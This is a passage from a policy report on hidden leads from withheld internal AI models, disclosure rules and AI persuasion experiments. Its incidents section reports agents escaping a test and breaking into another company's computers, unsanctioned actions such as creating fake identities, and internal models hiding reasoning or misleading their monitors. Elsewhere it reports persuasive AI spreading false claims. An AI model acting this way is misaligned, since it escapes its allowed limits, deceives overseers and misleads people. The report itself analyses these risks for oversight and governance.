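A lead could grow by itself if AI speeds up the leader's research. This feedback is the most important one in RAND's model of widening gaps. The best evidence for it comes from METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current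 acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR's central estimate from benchmark scores was a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later improvement look too large. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. If that is roughly right, most of the gain in individual productivity does not speed up the company's progress.

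The evidence from OpenAI suggests a smaller effect. On its internal version of Epoch AI's index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 percent more than Epoch AI's figure of 14. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Its researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

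These estimates imply very different rates of growth in a lead. A company that progresses 1.9 times as fast as its rival adds about 11 months to its lead in a year, while one that is 17 percent faster adds about two months. Both calculations assume that the rival does not speed up, but rivals use AI for research too. Better evidence is hard to get because few benchmarks of AI research include good human results for comparison, and experiments with and without AI help are very difficult to run accurately (METR, 2026).

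### Leads that outsiders cannot measure

Epoch AI can score only models with enough public test results, and it warns that its four-month figure may be too low because companies do not always release their best models. For example, its data list an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind as unreleased, with no score. Release dates can also hide a lead. If two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one finished its model in January and the other in May, the public lag is zero even though the first company has had four more months to train a successor.

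The lag estimates are therefore most reliable for companies that release their models quickly and least reliable for anyone who keeps a model secret, whose lead matters most to this report.

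## Models withheld in 2026 and how outsiders learned of them

Benchmark rankings leave out models that nobody outside the company can test, but outsiders learned of several such models in 2026 by other means. The table lists the main public cases. Anthropic has given the exact date its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview. For most of the other models, the third column gives only a date by which someone inside the company must already have been using them.

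| Case | What the model could do | Internal use began | Outsiders learned | How they learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers | 24 February | 7 April | Voluntary report |
| OpenAI models under test | Break out of a test environment and into another company's computers | By July | July | Incident |
| OpenAI's Astra | Possibly carry out critical cyberattacks | By early August | By 10 August | Voluntary report |
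| Anthropic's Model 2 | Code, work as an agent and generate data somewhat better than Mythos 5 | By mid-August | August | Voluntary report |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Solve or make progress on hundreds of open problems | By October | October | Visible output |
| Research version of Claude | Prove the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician | Probably by early October | 20 November | Visible output |
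| Strongest internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI | Far outperform the public models, while being hard to control | By November | 24 November | Leak |
| Models in cryptography tests at both companies | Find weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet | In "recent months" | 2 to 5 December | Government announcement, then voluntary report |

Outsiders cannot tell how many different models these rows describe. For example, the model behind OpenAI's mathematics papers may be one of those that employees described to Axios in November, or it may be an older one.

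In six of the eight cases, a company or its employee chose to publish something about the model. These include the mathematical results, because outsiders cannot see a proof until someone releases it. None of the eight cases began with an outsider noticing that a company was using a withheld model to win an argument, a contract or a vote. This may be because no company tried to, or because nobody noticed when one did.

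The table can't include models that no outsider has learned of, so its short delays are a poor guide to how long secrets last. Suppose companies finish ten models on the same day, announce five after six weeks and hide the other five for a year. A record compiled after three months would show five models with an average delay of six weeks, but the true average is (5 × 6 + 5 × 52) / 10 = 29 weeks.

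### What the companies announced

Mythos Preview was officially undisclosed for six weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, reports that early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff then found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic decided to offer it only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work, although the company's safety policy did not require this restriction.

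By the time Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the model had found thousands of flaws with no existing fix in common applications, according to Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026). Anthropic had also given it to outside testers by then, including government organisations, to examine risks such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company can therefore keep a model from the public and its rivals while a few officials know a good deal about it.

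Six weeks is not unusually long for a developer to keep a model internal before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. OpenAI gave GPT-5 to METR for testing only three weeks before its release, but may have been using it for longer.

In August, Anthropic revealed Model 2 in a risk report that also described Model 1, which was about as capable as the Mythos models. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company called Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and a noticeable improvement for internal work, but considered the improvement smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered such gains, so it is hard to tell from this description whether Model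 2 was, for example, three weeks or three months ahead of Mythos 5.

Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Unreleased models are thus a normal by-product of research, and the public record probably covers only a small share of them. Most are presumably no better than the models already on sale, so an outsider learns very little just from hearing that a company has one.

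OpenAI revealed Astra's abilities when it explained why it was delaying the model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company slowed the release after finding that Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks. In September OpenAI announced that it would release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. When the public and restricted versions of a model share a name, outsiders may easily underestimate what the company and its chosen testers can do.

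Companies have their own reasons to make these announcements. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. Announcing that a powerful model has been held back for safety can serve both aims. A company that planned to use its model to weaken a licensing bill would have much less reason to make such an announcement.

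### Proofs and broken ciphers

In October OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* mentions that they included solutions to open problems and some progress towards proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a full proof that he had worked on with an internal version of Claude.

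Engadget reports that the work took six weeks. If Alpöge used the internal version throughout, he must have had it by early October. He was eager to share the result, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he first messaged "Dario", apparently Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce it. He wrote that "there was a constraint to respect" but did not explain it. He then released the proof with very little publicity, in a four-page statement on his personal website.

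Unlike a company's description of its own model, the proof was something outsiders could check without trusting Anthropic. Alpöge had written it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. The proof ran to 17 million lines. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it one day later, after volunteers had done four things:

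1. They confirmed that the statement to be proved was really the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted a version of it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own computers and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. Several checking programs, some of them by third parties and in other programming languages, verified the proof itself.

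This shows what Alpöge and Claude achieved together, but not what Claude could have done alone. Alpöge chose the approach, which built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so he found a chain of transformations to replace it. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Their proof also does not show how well the same model would plan a lawsuit or persuade a minister.

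Companies have stronger reasons to hide results in cryptography, and here they told different people at different times. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack threatened any system in use. Anthropic had shared the HAWK attack with the scheme's designers in June, and had given advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners.

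The findings behind the joint statement of 5 December were more serious. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the government referred to the discoveries in a public call for faster adoption of *post-quantum* cryptography, newer methods based on different mathematics. The companies did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

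Officials could therefore prepare a response before the public knew the reason for it. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had also asked both companies to suspend the research. The companies appeared to be continuing their tests and argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

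Anthropic and OpenAI's experience partly supports this argument. IBM kept differential cryptanalysis to itself and the NSA for about sixteen years, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses within the same few months. It isn't publicly known whether they found the same ones. If they did, neither company had much of a lead in this area, however secret its model was.

### Incidents and leaks

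In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mills attributes the break-in to unreleased models. OpenAI announced the incident itself, but it probably could not have kept it secret for long because the victim was another company. At about the same time, Anthropic announced that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and SiliconANGLE reports that one of those models was unreleased. According to Fortune (2026), both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and safeguards.

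These incidents showed abilities that the companies had not planned to reveal, so they are better evidence than a demonstration the companies chose. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the break-in had started a broader shift in how the laboratories thought about building larger models safely. It also reports that Britain's AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Outside testers can therefore find behaviour that a company has missed or not reported, if the company gives them the model.

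Incidents mostly expose models that act on other people's computers. A model that only reads documents and advises five executives has few opportunities to cause an incident. If the laboratory from the opening example used its model only for strategy advice, outsiders would probably not learn of it through an incident.

The Axios report of 24 November is the clearest example of a leak. The people Mills interviewed described internal systems that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some thought a company that kept its best models internal could still sell products built with them for business, science or mathematics, without giving customers direct access to the models.

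In their replies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed that the stronger models existed. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company was responsible for its models from training onward, including its own use of them. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it, and had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

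Politicians reacted quickly. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who said the American people deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year. Such statements can come within hours of a leak, but they are not yet an effective response. The leak gave outsiders no names, dates or test scores, so they would have had trouble saying exactly what Congress should restrict.

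People outside the approved group may still gain access to a restricted model. SecurityWeek reported that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* linked the order to suspected use by China. Anthropic objected that the government was reacting to a "narrow potential jailbreak", meaning a way around the model's safeguards. Whichever account is right, a company that shares its model with dozens of partners has to consider that a rival may be among the users.

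### Whether companies will keep research models to themselves

AI researchers disagree about how common withholding will become. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. The interviewers asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 researchers who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company, government intervention or the version of the model.

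The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Ten researchers mentioned limited computing power, since a chip serving a customer cannot run an experiment at the same time. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. A company would then lose money by renting those chips to customers for less than $1 million. Six mentioned security, including the danger that rivals would distil a public model.

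Ten researchers, however, thought the need for money would discourage companies from keeping models secret. AI companies have to keep raising billions of dollars, and investors want to see growing revenue. One startup founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy for this reason. Seven expected governments to intervene, either gradually through rules on transparency and access, or abruptly. One researcher at a leading company imagined the FBI raiding a laboratory that kept a model to itself. Others noted that AI companies know little about most industries, so they could earn more by selling their models to people who know those industries well. Three doubted that a company could keep its advantage even if it tried, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other researchers make the same discoveries.

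The two sides may disagree less than their answers suggest. One researcher expected a company to keep its best model and use it to train cheaper ones for sale, which would bring in revenue without giving rivals the strongest model to copy. Events in 2026 came fairly close to this prediction. OpenAI released most of Astra's abilities and restricted the rest, while Anthropic sold Fable 5 widely and gave few people access to the more advanced Mythos 5.

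These answers are informed opinions from a small group, so the proportions should not be taken too seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, not chosen at random, and 25 agreed. They used an AI system to sort the answers into categories. By a looser count in the same study, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. "Internal" generally meant hidden from the public and customers, but not necessarily from government agencies.

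### What companies have to tell regulators

Three sets of rules require leading AI companies to give authorities some information about internal models. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act in December. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how signatories can comply with the AI Act. The table draws on Delaney and colleagues and on *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which compared the rules in January.

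| | Regular information on internal models | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Confidential summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Protection and an anonymous reporting channel for certain employees |
| RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Registration of large developers, renewed every two years |
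| EU Code | A general description of safety procedures, with detailed reports only for models that count as being on the market | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Duties to protect models against insiders and to assess risks throughout a model's life |

Both American laws also require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. But they require a detailed public report on a particular model only when the company makes that model available to someone outside. It is less clear how far the EU rules cover internal models. Kwon and Casper think a model that a company builds into its own working systems would usually count as on the market, but key parts of this interpretation remain untested.

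Kwon and Casper identify three gaps, one of which concerns scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" inside the organisation, but neither law defines the word. It might refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. If it refers to the number of users, a model reserved for five executives might not require a review, even though people who study AI-enabled coups worry about such narrow access.

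The rules are also written as if a model stays roughly the same between reports. An internal model may change every day as staff train it on the company's code, connect it to new tools or combine it with other models. A company could assess a model in January, make dozens of small changes in February and have a much more capable system by March. If it judged each change too small to matter, it would not have to update its disclosures before the next regular report.

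Regulators depend on the companies for nearly everything they know, and this is the hardest gap to close. An internal model leaves almost none of the traces that a public model leaves in user complaints, independent tests and press coverage. A federal bill from 2025 would have let officials demand a company's code, training data and model weights, but they would first have had to know which company to ask. New York's register of developers helps them identify companies, though it does not list internal models. The state laws require only summaries and give regulators no independent way to check them.

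Timing limits these rules further. Suppose the laboratory with the licensing bill sends California a summary at the end of February and its staff start using the new model in March. The next summary is due at the end of May, when half of the six-month lead has gone. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after only six weeks of internal use, so a model can go from undisclosed to public between two reports. Because the summaries concern catastrophic risks, a laboratory could probably also leave out that it used its model to write briefs and look for weak points in a legislative coalition.

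A June executive order lets the federal government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release, according to SecurityWeek. Companies take part voluntarily. The order also does not cover models that their makers never intend to release, such as Model 2.

### Proposals for better disclosure

Two proposals from April 2026 would give outsiders more information. In one, Delaney and colleagues want companies to write a new risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This would remove the three-month wait in the laboratory's case. For both misbehaviour by the model and misuse by insiders, the report would describe the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. To assess an insider's means, for instance, the company would measure how much more a person could do with the internal model than with a public one. Opportunity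 would include how many people have each level of access. The company would give the information about insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, since that information could help someone evade the safeguards.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest questions in four areas: what internal models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards they have and who governs them. Several of the questions bear directly on temporary advantages:

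- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What share of the company's internal computing goes to running them?
- How long do they work without human direction?
- Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they?
- Which uses does the company prohibit?

An official with answers to these questions could notice that a company had a much better model than the ones it sold, was running it on a large share of its chips and had restricted it to senior management. None of these facts would prove misuse, but together they would be a good reason to ask what the managers were doing with the model.

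Disclosure also has risks. If a company reported a sudden increase in internal computing, competitors could infer that a major project was under way, and Charnock and colleagues worry that they would respond by speeding up their own research. They propose that companies publish only general summaries and give details to regulators or to auditors who have signed confidentiality agreements. Anthropic has already published some information of this kind, reporting that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average.

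Both proposals depend on honest answers. Independent testers can check some of them, and Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. But testers can examine only the models and systems a company gives them, so a company that wanted to conceal its strongest model could offer its second-best one instead.

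### Finding a secret project

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how countries could check whether a rival was breaking an AI agreement. They thought whistleblower programmes and staff interviews were likely to work, since both have strong precedents and can test almost any kind of claim. Employees can reveal what a model does and what managers want from it, which satellite images can't show.

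A secret is much more likely to get out when many people know it. Suppose each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in any month, independently of the others. If 2,000 employees use the model, the chance that at least one talks in the first month is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 percent. If only five executives know, the chance over an entire six-month lead is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3 percent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the calculation suggests that whistleblowing is much more likely to expose a widely used internal model than a small conspiracy. People in a small group of allies may also be less likely to talk than random employees.

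Legal protection may also fail to cover the employees whose disclosures matter most. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A lobbyist at the laboratory who discovered that the model was inventing constituents would probably fall outside this group. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. Insiders sometimes talk anyway, as the sources for the Axios report did, but those sources mostly described danger from the models themselves. Employees may be less willing to expose a plan that benefits their employer, particularly if they own shares in it.

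A government project might have to hide its computers as well as its model. Scher and Thiergart expected secret data centres to be difficult to detect, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across many smaller sites. They recommended tracking advanced AI chips instead. Only a few firms make them, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and monitor where they go. Measuring a site's electricity use is a weaker method, since it is hard to tell from that alone whether chips are training a new model or running an old one.

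Tracking chips would help much less against a leading AI company, because its data centres are already known. Outsiders might still see indirect signs of how it uses its latest model. For example, if the company moved many of its chips from customers to its own staff, customers might notice slower service or tighter usage limits. But a chip shortage or a sudden rise in demand could produce the same signs, so they would justify only further questions.

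Foreign intelligence services may learn of a model before the public does, by recruiting an employee or breaking into the company's network. Little public evidence shows how much they know about the strongest internal models. A service that found one might keep quiet so that it could steal the model or protect its source. Swiss intelligence likewise exploited what it learned about Crypto AG. Even if a rival state discovers a holder's advantage, the voters and officials the holder is trying to influence may not know about it.

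## Experiments on how strongly AI persuades and how long the effect lasts

A withheld model gives its holder an advantage in persuading people only if it is more persuasive than the models everyone else can use. In experiments with tens of thousands of people, researchers have measured how persuasive public models are, and in some cases they checked months later how much of the effect remained.

Most of these experiments follow the same design. Participants read a statement about a policy and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. They then chat with an AI instructed to argue for the statement, and rate it again. Other participants, chosen at random, chat about a neutral topic, so that researchers can subtract any change that would have happened anyway. If agreement rises from 45 to 58 after the persuasive chat and from 45 to 46 after the neutral one, the effect is 12 points. This is the average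 change in agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides. It could mean that everyone moved by 12 points, or that a quarter of them moved by 48 and the rest did not move.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

The most demanding test so far compared AI with people with proven skill and good reasons to try hard. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The six AI models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the experiments covered ten British policy questions, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

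| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's advantage over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics seven days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
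| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved people by about 13 points, more than any of the human groups. The tournament had 1,154 entrants and four elimination rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for, and the best persuader in the group could win £1,000. Because group averages might hide a few exceptional individuals, the researchers also estimated each layperson's and debater's effect. The best of them, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average in those experiments.

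The coaching tool let debaters argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance. The gap between each group and the AI in its own experiment was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

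The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when its replies were both shortened and slowed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In one condition, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. The estimated difference between the AI and the debaters was then 0.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

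The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Real campaign staff could do both, so the experiments may overstate AI's advantage over them. But a campaign that pastes in long prepared answers could just as easily use AI to write them.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also get people to give money. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, a professional fundraiser or an AI that discussed a neutral topic, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The 18 fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can change people's actions as well as their survey answers, although participants could give no more than £1.

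### Why the number of claims matters

The AI that could write freely made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, while the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how much they changed people's views. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. When the researchers slowed the AI, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well they felt understood.

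An earlier and much larger study had a similar result. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, giving the models one of eight persuasion strategies, such as storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

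These results don't prove that the claims themselves persuade people, because slowing the AI changed the length, speed and content of its messages together. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) give three possible explanations for the link between the number of claims and persuasion: each claim may add a little, more claims may make it more likely that one of them suits the listener, or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

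Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found evidence against a simple version of the claims explanation. They had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Conversations with more named sources and numbers did not change people's views more, although the ratings measured how prominent evidence was, not how many claims were made. Persuasion was most strongly linked to suggestions to act, such as calling a state representative. But a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people it has already convinced, so this link doesn't show that such suggestions persuade people.

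### False claims that nobody notices

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) checked the AI's claims with an automated fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals. It rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. The more persuasive versions of the AI were often less truthful. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78 percent of claims were accurate under other strategies, but only 62 percent were accurate when it was told to rely on information. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training, strategy and personal details would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of the claims inaccurate.

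In the 2026 experiments, participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims were linked as closely as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. A holder who spreads falsehoods this way is therefore less likely to be caught by the people it talks to than by outsiders who compare those conversations.

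The holder might not gain much from lying, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions in the 2025 study, false claims also gave no extra benefit after adjusting for the total number of claims. A model that can find enough true claims may be just as persuasive without false ones. David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, pointed out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that a model can still mislead by leaving out certain facts.

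### Elections and less familiar questions

People are harder to persuade about a choice they have already thought about. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which AI argued for a candidate in the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The largest American shift was 3.9 points, among likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris model. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts this at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements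 tested in 2016 and 2020.

The effect reached double digits when Lin and colleagues asked people in Massachusetts about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most people had probably thought less about the measure than about the presidential race. A bill to license AI companies may be closer to the ballot measure for ordinary voters, but the officials who decide on it know the subject much better. In the 2026 experiments, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

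Lin and colleagues also asked people whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris was 2.1 percentage points higher after people talked with the pro-Harris model than before. At this rate, the candidate in the earlier example, who is 20,000 votes behind among a million voters, would need about 470,000 conversations to draw level if every vote gained came from the opponent, or 940,000 if every vote came from people who would otherwise have supported neither candidate. The changes in voting intention would also have to last until election day.

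### How quickly the effect fades

Three sets of experiments measured how much of the persuasive effect remained later. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, some participants rated the same policy again after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that roughly a third of the effect in the American election experiment remained after a similar time. The follow-up with the longest delay was in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted their participants again. The 2,782 people who answered the policy questions had held their conversations 5 to 10 months earlier, with a median of 10 months.

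| Persuader | Effect at first (points) | Effect later (points) | Share left | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first conversation (2025) | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% | 1 month |
| GPT-4o, second conversation (2025) | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% | 1 month |
| 200-word message written by GPT-4o (2025) | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% | 1 month |
| AI models (2026) | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% | 5 to 10 months |
| Human persuaders (2026) | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% | 5 to 10 months |

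AI's advantage over human persuaders shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. AI's remaining effect of 1.9 points is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' remaining effect of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance.

These figures do not fit a constant rate of decay. If 40 percent of the effect survived each month, as the one-month results suggest, only about 0.01 percent would be left after ten months, and the original 12.9 points would have shrunk to about 0.001 points. For 14 percent to be left after ten months, people would have to keep about 82 percent of the effect each month, about twice the share they kept after the first month.

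A better description is that most of the effect fades early and a small part stays. One formula that fits is

share left after *t* months = 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.3^*t*.

The formula gives 40 percent after one month, 22 percent after two and 14 percent after ten. The temporary part halves about every two and a half weeks. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines experiments that used different models, topics and participants, and other curves would fit equally well. Nobody has measured whether the remaining 14 percent continues to fade after ten months.

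Suppose the laboratory from the opening example talks to voters in March and its rivals catch up in September. By then, nearly all of the temporary part of the effect has faded. But if the legislature votes on the licensing bill a week after the conversations, most of the effect remains. Persuasion is therefore better suited to swaying a decision on a known date than to building support that outlasts a lead.

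The 21 pence effect on donations had clearly not lasted to the follow-up, about four and a half months after the conversations. Participants then received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither those who had talked with Claude nor those who had talked with a fundraiser gave detectably more than the others, though a small effect could have been missed.

It is uncertain whether the additional effect of a holder's stronger model would fade faster than the rest of its effect, more slowly or at the same rate. At first, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people almost 3 points more than reading its 200-word message did. A month later the difference was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The extra persuasion from conversation had faded faster than the effect of the message. In the 2026 experiments, by contrast, the share of the effect that remained was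 at least as large for AI as for human persuaders.

### What a stronger model adds

An advantage that AI has over people doesn't necessarily give the holder of a secret model an advantage over its rivals. For example, any public model can write 300 words in a second, so a rival can use that ability too.

The persuasive advantage of the holder's lead can be estimated from the computing power used in a model's main stage of training. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a tenfold increase in this computing power was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion, when the leading models had a total effect of roughly 10.6 points. If the holder's model were trained with ten times as much computing power as its rival's, and the extra effect faded at the same rate as the rest of the effect, the advantage would be 1.6 points initially, 0.6 after a month and 0.2 after ten months.

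Even the 1.6-point estimate is uncertain for the strongest models. The relationship between size and persuasion was clearest among open models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way. Size had no reliable effect among models that companies had finished training with their own methods. GPT-4o persuaded people more than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 did, although those two models were probably much larger.

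*Post-training*, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, could affect persuasiveness more than scale does. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. That difference is larger than the gain the study estimated from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The holder of a secret model might therefore have a large advantage in persuasion that nobody would guess from the model's size.

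Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. The more successful method used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The system wrote at least 12 replies each time and sent the one that the second model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect for two open models, but only 0.6 on average for models from leading companies. It raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, according to the study's 2025 preprint. That made the small model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

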